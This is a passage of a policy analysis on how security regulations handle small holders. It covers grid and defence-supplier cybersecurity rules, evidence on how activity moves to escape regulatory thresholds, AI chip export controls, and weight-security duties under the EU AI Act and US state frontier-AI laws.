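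The opposition came from two individuals, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, who thought the standard too weak because it required companies to detect malicious traffic but set no deadline for responding to it. FERC replied that low-impact sites must already have a response plan, and Folkerth reads the new duty as implying that a company must use that plan when it detects something. That reading is reasonable, but a small utility may have nobody on duty at night to see the alert. Haddad suggested regional security centres that could monitor several utilities, and a federal task force to help small ones. A shared centre could help a small utility more than a written deadline it has no staff to meet. FERC declined to recommend the task force because it was outside the scope of the rule.

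### Defence suppliers: the level follows the information

The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers two kinds of unclassified information held by defence suppliers. Federal contract information is non-public material that a supplier receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of military equipment, is more sensitive, and laws or government policies require holders to protect it.

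An earlier design had five levels. According to Defense and Munitions, a trade magazine, the department cut these to three to make the programme simpler for small and medium-sized businesses.

| Level | Information held | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones, such as limiting who can log in | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled information | 110 from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or an outside assessor, every three years |
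| 3 | Controlled information that needs the most protection | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

A company's required security level does not depend on how many people it employs. A machine shop with five staff and a controlled drawing must meet the same 110 requirements as an aircraft manufacturer with the same drawing. This is close to an equivalent standard and follows the equal-harm argument.

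The level applies to a computer system, as the grid ratings do. ISI's *CMMC 48 CFR Clears Regulatory Review* quotes the contract notice, which requires the stated level for each system that will "process, store, or transmit" the protected information. The machine shop could therefore keep its controlled drawings on two separate computers and leave its payroll and marketing systems out of the Level 2 assessment. That makes an equivalent standard much more affordable for a small firm. However, the shop would have to maintain the separation, because emailing a drawing to an ordinary office account brings that account within the requirement.

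### How the duty passes to subcontractors

Suppose the aircraft manufacturer has a contract that requires Level 2 with an outside assessment. It sends a controlled drawing to the machine shop, which sends it to a company that plates the finished part. Both subcontractors then need a Level 2 outside assessment. If the plating company can work from an order containing only federal contract information, it needs only Level 1.

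The manufacturer and the machine shop therefore have a reason to share less. If they remove the controlled details from a drawing, they may be able to use a cheaper supplier, and there is one fewer copy of those details to steal.

Subcontractors' requirements match the main contract's less closely at Level 3. A subcontractor that handles controlled information on such a contract needs at least Level 2 with an outside assessment, so it may not have to meet the 24 requirements that Level 3 adds. The department may have thought few small firms could meet them, but an attacker capable enough to justify Level 3 could target the subcontractor instead.

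The Department of Defense enforces the duty through contracts. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) bars officials from awarding or extending a contract that includes the requirement, or taking up an option on it, if the supplier has no current passing result. Suppliers must come forward to get the work, so the government doesn't have to search for every small holder as it did with chemical plants. A developer of an AI model could write a similar clause into its agreements with hosts and contractors. The method depends on each customer knowing where its information goes next, which becomes harder several steps down the supply chain.

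Outside IT firms are a possible weak point. Mondaq's *Countdown to Compliance* explains that a provider does not need its own certificate if it holds only security data, such as the passwords to a supplier's protected systems, and none of the controlled information. An assessor can examine the provider's services as part of the supplier's assessment. However, an intruder who breaches a provider serving 50 small suppliers could have a way into all of them. NERC had the same worry about vendors that serve many power companies.

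### What it costs and how far it has gone

DefenseScoop reported that, under the proposed rule's estimates, a Level 1 self-assessment would cost a small firm nearly $6,000 and a larger one about $4,000. A Level 2 self-assessment, including the required yearly statements, would cost a small firm over $37,000. These figures exclude the cost of the security itself, most of which the department says suppliers already owed under earlier contracts. A small firm that had never met those terms could face a much larger bill.

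A cost of $6,000 is $300 per employee for a firm with 20 employees, while $4,000 is $2 per employee for a firm with 2,000. The department has reduced the burden by letting many firms assess themselves and by phasing in the programme, but it has not exempted small firms from this fixed cost.

The contract rule from the Department of Defense (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025. The department chose a three-year phase-in partly to limit the financial impact on small firms, as Friedman (2025), in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*, reported. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* gives the official estimates of how many small firms the rule would affect, counting subcontractors:

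| Year | Small firms affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,104 |
| 2 | 5,565 |
| 3 | 18,554 |
| 4 onwards | 229,818 |

There will be a twelvefold jump in Year 4 because the programme will then cover nearly every contract that involves protected information. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products will remain exempt. If each of the 229,818 firms did only a Level 1 assessment, the total cost would be nearly $1.4 billion a year.

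At the start of October 2026 the programme was still in its first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessments. Under the rule's schedule, outside assessments become a regular condition of Level 2 contracts on 10 November 2026, and the programme applies in full two years later. The first year was therefore a poor test of whether small suppliers will give up defence work or whether there are enough assessors. The department expected only about 1,100 small firms to be affected that year, less than half a percent of the eventual number. A shortage of assessors would hurt small firms most if large contractors booked the available assessors first, and a firm that had met every requirement could still lose a contract while waiting to be assessed.

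### Is it more than paperwork?

A company can write a good security plan and never follow it. The risk is greater at minor sites, where inspectors come less often. Folkerth notes that an audit of a power company's low-impact duties can cover six years. Some companies have tried to produce their evidence of electronic access control during the audit, which may show that the controls worked that day but not during the rest of the six years. Folkerth advises companies to record every change to their access rules so that an auditor can check any date.

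*Insufficient Commitment to Low Impact Programs*, HSI's summary of a NERC report from August 2024, lists weak commitment to these sites among the report's themes. HSI sells training, so it has an interest in the finding, and the summary does not show how many companies were at fault. But the finding fits the 2019 survey, in which some companies planned to do only what the rules required.

A company can also follow the rules and remain easy to attack if the rules are too weak. Until July 2029, a power company can comply fully at a low-impact site without verifying the people who connect to it remotely over a modern network, and better audits would not fix that. The Orion attack showed another limit, because the intruders came in through software that customers had good reason to trust. NERC noted that even companies that did not use Orion could be at risk through suppliers that did. The new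 duty to detect malicious traffic could help a company notice such an attack, but it would not keep the software out.

CMMC responds to the paperwork problem. Suppliers' contracts already required them to protect this information, and the programme mainly adds a check on whether they do. Self-assessment is the weakest form of check because a firm that needs the contract is grading its own work, though legal liability gives it some reason to be honest. BDO warns that a supplier that misrepresents its security could lose the contract or face a claim under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

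Once outside assessments begin, the department could compare their results with the grades many firms will already have given themselves for the same systems. If the two were close, it could let more small firms assess themselves, which would save them money. Large gaps would mean that many of the passing results from the first year were unreliable. Even a perfect score would show only that the controls were in place when the assessor visited. To find out whether the controls prevent theft, the department would also have to compare how often certified and uncertified suppliers lose information, allowing for firms with better monitoring discovering more of their own breaches.

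## Do duties below a threshold close gaps or move activity elsewhere?

When a security duty starts to cover smaller holders, some comply, some give up the technology, and some carry on in a place or form that the duty doesn't cover. Thieves may change their plans too. The public is safer only if the extra protection outweighs the danger that has moved outside the duty's coverage. Economists and criminologists have measured such shifts in drug markets, labour law, lending and ordinary crime. Their results range from very little movement to almost complete replacement of the activity the rule had stopped.

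### Six ways to escape a duty

| Move | Example | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink to stay under the threshold | A firm stops hiring at 49 employees because new duties start at 50 | Little, unless the number of employees is what makes the firm dangerous |
| Split a holding | A hospital puts two radioactive sources in separate locked rooms | Lower from burglars, unchanged from an employee with both keys |
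| Relocate | A drug producer moves to another country | The danger moves with the producer |
| Switch to a substitute | A factory replaces a toxic gas with a milder chemical | Lower if the substitute really is safer |
| Go unregistered | A warehouse keeps its chemicals but never reports them | Higher, because no official knows to check |
| Stop | A laboratory destroys its samples | Lower, unless its customers turn to a less careful supplier |

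A regulator will want some of these moves, since replacing a dangerous material with a safer one is often better than guarding it. But a count of departures, like the one DHS kept for chemical plants, does not by itself show whether the hazard has fallen or moved.

### Drug ingredients and the cold-medicine trade

For decades, many methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Making these chemicals takes a large industrial plant, so drug producers had to get them from the legal trade. A few big manufacturers supplied millions of small buyers, and the government had to decide how far down that chain to regulate.

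Federal controls on methamphetamine ingredients began with a 1988 law that covered bulk powder but not processed forms such as tablets. Congress restricted some tablets in 1993. It tightened the quantity limits in 1996 and again in 2000, but both times exempted medicine in blister packs. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, report that each of these federal efforts led producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated. Many laboratories ended up using ordinary consumer medicines, the smallest holdings of all.

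Cunningham and Liu (2003) examined methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in three western states after four of the federal rules took effect. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule. Across the three states, they fell by 48% to 71% after the 1995 rule and by 38% to 61% after the 1997 rule. The remaining rule had no such effect, and the other three lost almost all of theirs within 6 to 24 months.

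Reuter and Caulkins (2003) compared that study's findings with other signs of drug use in an editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* The 1989 result looked weaker, because emergency-department cases involving other drugs also fell by about 25% that year, during a crackdown on cocaine. The 1995 result had more support. In San Diego, for example, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. After the 1997 rule, the rate fell in only one of the five cities with the highest rates.

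The 1995 case also has the most detailed follow-up. That May, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients used nationally to make methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50%, and use among arrestees by 55%. They found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

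Prices were more or less back to normal within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months, according to The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*. A brief spike in California could be hard to see in broader figures, which may also explain why Reuter and Caulkins saw no price rise in 1995 in the official series they used.

Reuter and Caulkins point out that a rule's benefit depends on its total effect over time, so a large initial drop can be misleading when a recovery like this follows. The same applies to any security duty. If admissions fall by half and then climb steadily back to normal over 18 months, the total reduction equals only four and a half months of normal admissions. Shops, manufacturers and patients may go on bearing the rule's costs for years, so a rule that was well worth its costs in the first year could be a poor one by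 the tenth.

### What the retail limits achieved

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much of these medicines a shop could sell to a customer and made shops keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most of these states also required customers to show identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. These rules were close to a baseline duty on the smallest vendors.

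The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had just introduced a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. They found that the laws cut the number of laboratories police discovered by 36%. The number fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces at a time, and 22% for larger ones, although the last figure was not statistically significant. They estimated that total production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

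None of this seems to have reduced drug use. The price did not rise, and the laws had no measurable effect on arrests or on positive drug tests at work or in hospital. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that people could get methamphetamine made outside their own state, which fits DEA evidence that imports from Mexico increased around the same time.

The study's evidence that the number of laboratories fell is stronger than its evidence that drug use did not change. If the new logbooks helped police find laboratories, the true fall was larger than 36%. The drug tests could miss a modest fall in the amount people took, because a urine test detects methamphetamine for three to five days and halving the dose shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours. The workplace figures also end in April 2006, too soon to show much about states that acted late.

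Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found a similar pattern when they studied a stricter law that made the medicines available only by prescription. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small domestic laboratories but are unlikely to change drug use much, because production may move out of state.

*The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* describes how Mexican manufacturers eventually overtook American ones with a different production method that allowed larger batches and higher purity. By 2010, that method produced most of the methamphetamine available in the United States. The ingredient controls were probably only part of the reason for this shift, but they had removed many small competitors.

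Closing a laboratory still helped its neighbours, because these laboratories produce toxic waste and sometimes catch fire. A security duty on small holders could similarly reduce accidents and break-ins where it applies without reducing the total supply to criminals.

These studies are a better guide to how determined thieves would respond than to how honest holders would. Drug producers were already breaking the law and had paying customers to keep. A university laboratory would lose a great deal by moving its work somewhere illegal, so it is more likely to comply or stop.

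### The firm with 49 employees

French labour law provides an unusually clear example of honest firms avoiding a threshold. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative, and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff. In 2000, far fewer French manufacturing firms had 50 employees than had 49.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, which they revised in 2016, used this bulge to work out what the duties cost. In their model a firm with n employees produces αf(n), where α is the ability of its manager, and pays each employee a wage w. Above 49 employees the firm also pays a fixed cost F, and the duties multiply its wage bill by τ. If n is the best size it could choose above the threshold, the firm will stay at 49 when:

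αf(49) − 49w > αf(n) − τwn − F

The left side is the profit from staying small, and the right side is the profit from growing and taking on the duties. A firm with a very able manager grows anyway, because staying at 49 employees would waste too much of that ability. A firm that would otherwise have 52 or 55 employees loses little by stopping at 49, so most of the firms that avoid the duties are those that would have been just above the threshold.

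Using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Most of that cost rose with the number of employees, whereas the usual case for exempting small firms assumes a large fixed cost. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The higher figure reflects unemployment that results when wages cannot fall to offset the cost of the duties, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a security rule in another country.

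Small firms might defend a threshold that exempts them. In the version of the model with flexible wages, their profits rise by about 7%, because the duties on larger firms push wages down and small firms do not pay for those duties. An exempt AI company could likewise gain from a security rule that applied only to its larger rivals.

The study measures firms' size and output, so it doesn't show whether people at firms with 49 employees were less safe. It does show that thousands of law-abiding managers will adjust their business to a legal threshold. The French threshold imposes several duties at once. Phasing them in as firms grow would give each firm less reason to stay just below any one threshold.

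### Lending that could move and lending that could not

After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, American banks faced tighter rules than "shadow banks", which make loans but do not take deposits. In a 2018 paper, Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru found that shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. They estimated that differences in regulation accounted for about 60% of this growth and better technology for about 30%. Attributing all of the growth to regulation would therefore considerably overstate how much lending the rules displaced.

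Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022) studied the $10 trillion American mortgage market in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*. They found that shadow banks took over from banks in loans that a lender can easily sell, but were much less able to replace banks where the lender had to finance the loan and keep it on its own books.

The same test can help predict when a security duty will push activity elsewhere. Work that depends on a licensed reactor or a high-containment laboratory is hard to move, because few other sites could host it. A small AI developer that rents all its computers can move its model to a new host in another country within days. To prevent this, the duty would have to apply to the hosts as well, or cover enough countries that the developer would gain little by moving.

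### Whether thieves simply go next door

Criminologists have long argued about whether better locks, lighting and cameras prevent crime or just move it elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of such measures, which gave 574 observations of possible side effects. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27%, crime also fell beyond the protected place or target, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

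Diffusion can happen when offenders do not know exactly where the extra protection ends. If half the laboratories in a city fit alarms, a burglar who can't tell which half may leave all of them alone. In the 13 studies where Guerette and Bowers could compare the reduction in crime at the protected site with the change nearby, any crime that moved to the surrounding area tended to be smaller than the reduction.

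This supports the case for duties on small holders and weakens the assumption that thieves will always find the least protected target. But the evaluations mostly concern ordinary crime, much of it opportunistic. Someone who steals a car because it is unlocked may not bother to look for another, whereas a foreign intelligence service that wants a particular AI model will probably try every company that has it. Many evaluations also looked for displacement only in nearby streets, but an online intruder can switch to a target on another continent. The 26% figure is therefore probably too low for theft of model weights.

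### AI chips built to fit under the limit

American export controls on AI chips are the closest case to AI security, and they produced most of the moves in the table above. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips.

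Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the A800. It had the same computing power as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which made it legal to sell without a licence. Chinese buyers lost some speed when they linked many chips together, but very little otherwise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the 2022 rule. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced data-exchange speed with performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area. BIS also created a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the new limit but go against the rule's original purpose. A seller may have to notify BIS before exporting one, and BIS can then restrict it.

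Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, for the new limits. It has about 15% of the power of Nvidia's H100 by the measure BIS uses, total processing performance (TPP), but it has plenty of memory and runs trained models well. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. Nvidia had twice designed a chip to fall just below the threshold, but buyers lost far more performance the second time. A regulator that repeatedly closes gaps can therefore make avoidance less useful, even if it never stops it.

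Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists this among the things the controls cannot prevent by themselves, along with renting chips through the cloud and diverting them through third countries.

A threshold can also apply to the quantity of chips. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), one exemption would have let a single recipient obtain up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied separately to each recipient and each year, so over three years one recipient could have built up about 5,100 H100s, and three recipients working together could have had more than 15,000. Nobody knows how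 many buyers would have split their orders, because BIS never enforced the rule and has now withdrawn it.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A company in China that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider shipped nothing to the user. In May 2025 BIS became more cautious, though it stopped well short of a general ban. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS would treat supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of possible military use.

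Trade figures fit the idea that demand moved. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of advanced American chips as BIS tightened the controls. In a January 2025 interview for ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

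Patel thought much of this capacity was for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese firms, but he also named Microsoft among the builders. Data centres were multiplying in many countries at the time, and some would have been built in Malaysia without any export rule. The figures are therefore some evidence of displacement, but they don't measure how large it was.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule aimed at rentals. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s. The threshold is less than half the old low-volume exemption, and it applies to the total computing power those companies can access, however many shipments the chips arrived in.

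The new rule deals with several of the moves that weakened earlier ones:

- **Splitting.** Linked data centres count as one, even if the only link between them is digital.
- **Company structure.** The exporter must find out whether the data centre's customers have owners in a restricted country.
- **Silence.** If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt.
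- **Later changes.** A data centre that already has the chips may need permission before it starts renting them to restricted customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

BIS also added licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report every month. Reporting is a lighter duty than licensing, but it still lets BIS see what these recipients are doing.

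Customers can still move some activity elsewhere. Ansari points out that a customer can divide its work among several providers. A company that rented 750 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres would have 3,000 in total, and none of the four would be over the threshold. To train one large model, it would have to link the data centres, and BIS might then count them as a single facility. It could run many copies of a smaller model without linking them. The rule also does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so some Chinese customers may rent there instead. That could be an improvement for the US government, because its officials can investigate an American host more easily than a foreign one.

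The rule's legal basis is less secure. BIS now says a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised companies that had relied on BIS's advice. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. If a court finds that it did, the duty could end after companies have spent money on complying.

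### Smuggling and licensed sales

Smugglers leave no reliable record, so estimates vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Grunewald and Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The low end would be a minor problem for American policy, but the high end would mean that a large part of the trade had moved to illegal channels.

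By late 2026 officials were acting against some suspected channels. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company accused of helping provide restricted chips to China, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Nvidia also announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips were.

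At the same time, the government had made legal sales easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. It limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen remote users. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, more than six times the median smuggling estimate for 2024. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved.

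These changes make it very hard to tell what the controls have achieved. If smuggling fell in 2026, better enforcement might have been the reason, or buyers might have been waiting for legal chips. The rental rule is too new to have measurable effects, and on 1 December members of Congress were still trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The controls have probably made advanced computing more expensive and less convenient for Chinese companies, since smuggling, renting abroad and combining weaker chips all take extra money and effort. How much less computing power they ended up with is unknown.

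Better monitoring could narrow the uncertainty. Ansari reports that cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to avoid, but they could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough.

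### How many departures would cancel the gain?

The earlier example of 21 holders of the same file can show how much activity could move elsewhere before a security duty lost its benefit. In that example, reducing each of the 20 smaller holders' yearly risk of theft from 5% to the licensed holder's 1% cut the chance of at least one theft in a year from 64.5% to 19.0%.

Suppose some of the smaller holders respond to the duty by moving to channels with a 20% yearly risk of theft, such as a careless host in a country with no security rules. If k holders move and the others comply, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99^(21 − k) × 0.8^k. The table compares this with the chance if those k holders instead delete the file, or keep it at their old 5% risk.

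| Holders that leave | They delete the file | They keep it at 5% risk | They move to 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 22.3% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 25.4% | 47.1% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 28.5% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 15.7% | 31.3% | 65.5% |

If four holders move to the 20% channel, the public is slightly worse off than with no duty, even though 16 smaller holders meet the full standard. Each move cancels the gain from about four holders who comply. If those four had deleted their copies instead, the duty would have worked better than if they had stayed.

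The result depends on how risky the new channel is. With a 10% risk of theft there, nine of the 20 holders would have to leave before the duty did more harm than good. A holder that leaves might even be safer for a while if thieves did not know it had the file. But a holder that hands its copy to a careless partner may create several new copies, which would make each departure worse than the table shows.

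A lighter duty can reduce risk more than a strict one if the strict one drives holders elsewhere. If the light duty only halves the smaller holders' risk but drives nobody away, and the strict duty drives two holders into the 20% channel, the overall risk is 40.3% under the light duty and 47.1% under the strict one. If the strict duty drives away only one holder, it is still the better option, with an overall risk of 34.6%.

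The light duty also produces a smaller gain, which three departures would cancel, compared with four for the strict duty. It is the better choice only if it keeps more holders within the rule. The regulator therefore needs to know how many more holders would leave under the strict duty and where they would go, but this information is not available for AI developers or biological laboratories.

### When movement is large and when it is small

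Much of the activity is likely to move elsewhere when people can easily get the same result another way. Drug producers found new ingredients and then new countries, and users barely noticed. An AI developer that finds a security duty too expensive might stop training its own model and build on an open-weight one instead. The public would be no safer if the open model were just as dangerous.

A rule is harder to avoid when supply is concentrated, at least for a time. Dobkin and Nicosia attribute the sharp effect in 1995 to the small number of suppliers, and doubt that the government could repeat it for drugs with more scattered sources. Advanced AI chips also come from very few companies, so a duty on sellers has a better chance of working than a duty on thousands of small users. Once several people have copies of a model, its supply is no longer concentrated in this way.

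It also matters how large the new burden at the threshold is relative to what a holder gains by operating openly. Defence suppliers accept expensive security rules because the Defense Department will not give them work otherwise. A small firm with no government contracts, grants or large customers has less to lose by leaving, and a regulator might keep it by paying for part of its security or offering it a protected host.

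Rules that cover a whole market leave fewer places for activity to move. The 35 state laws on cold medicine had little effect on drug use, partly because supplies could come from elsewhere, and even a national law did not apply in Mexico. The new chip rule covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, but enforcing it abroad depends on customers answering chip sellers honestly.

Moving activity elsewhere also does less damage when officials can see it. Regulators could require a holder that no longer wants to be covered by a security rule to show that it has deleted the file, returned the source or passed it to somebody with adequate protection. This would not stop a holder determined to disappear, but it would help regulators tell a laboratory that had destroyed its samples from one that had moved them to a cheaper building.

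## Which AI holders fall below current thresholds, and what security do they owe?

At the start of December 2026, most small AI holders had no security duty under AI law. The European Union imposes one on any developer whose model exceeds a training-compute threshold. Three American states also apply a revenue test, which excludes a developer with a very powerful model but few customers. Several federal proposals would change the American thresholds, but Congress had not passed any of them by that date.

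### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

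Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of the developer's revenue or head count. The developer of a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold mainly has to document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act does not require it to protect the model's weights.

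The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it. Designation brings the full Article 55 duty, so the EU can hold one small developer to the same standard as developers above the threshold without lowering the threshold for everyone. But officials must first learn about the model, and developers below the threshold don't have to notify them.

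The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Those who sign its security chapter must say which kinds of thief their defences should stop, including at least insiders and non-government outsiders. They must protect the weights until they publish or securely delete them. The chapter exempts a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

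A firm that modifies someone else's model may also become responsible for it. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular purpose, normally uses a tiny fraction of that. If the original model has systemic risk and the firm cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

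### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

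All three laws have the same two thresholds. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up can raise billions of dollars and remain below the revenue threshold.

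Only large frontier developers have a duty concerning the security of weights. The amendment in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Among other subjects, the framework must cover how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by staff or outsiders. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the same item for California. Illinois has it too, but developers there do not need a framework until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

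This is a duty to have a security plan and follow it. The New York text sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer with modest plans could comply by carrying them out. Extending the same duty to smaller frontier developers would therefore burden them less than the phrase "equivalent standard" suggests, but it would also guarantee less protection. Illinois also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, which should show whether they do what they have promised.

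A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. The report gives a contact, the release date, the model's languages and intended uses, and similar facts. ZwillGen describes the same requirement in California. None of the required items covers how the developer protects the model's weights.

The smaller developer must also report a "critical safety incident", within 72 hours in New York. But New York's definition counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A start-up that finds somebody has copied its weights therefore has no theft to report under the RAISE Act until a person is hurt and the start-up can connect the injury to the stolen copy. Other developers that the same thief might target next would get no warning. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that under SB 53, too, whether a theft of weights must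 be reported depends on its results, and the Illinois bill has the same condition as New York's.

Enforcement is also weaker below the revenue line. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but the penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report a theft that led to a death would break the law but not face that penalty.

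New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements. Smaller developers do not file, so the state may not learn of them until they release a model, which could have been stolen long before then. Category 3 radioactive sources are similarly missing from the American national registry.

The RAISE Act does not apply to accredited New York colleges and universities to the extent that they do academic research on AI, even if they hold the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Illinois's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold.

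### What New York left out

An early New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act would have covered more holders because it had no revenue test. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing power for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on such models in total. The well-funded start-up would have been covered as soon as its spending passed both thresholds.

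The early version also dealt with three ways of ending up with a dangerous model while staying outside the rules:

- **Copying a larger model's abilities.** It covered models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its answers so that it gains similar abilities.
- **Waiting until training ends.** A developer whose planned model would take it over the line had to have a written security protocol before training began.
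- **Buying the model.** A company that acquired full rights to a frontier model took on the seller's duties as well.

It required protection against sophisticated thieves. It also required reporting of stolen weights when the theft was evidence of greater risk, even if no injury had occurred. The maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million, ten times the current maximum.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely adopted California's approach. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the law took California's definition of covered models and dropped a test based on the cost of computing. These changes made compliance easier for companies operating in both states, but they also removed the provisions that would have applied to the holders most likely to have a dangerous model and little revenue.

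### The FRONTIER Act

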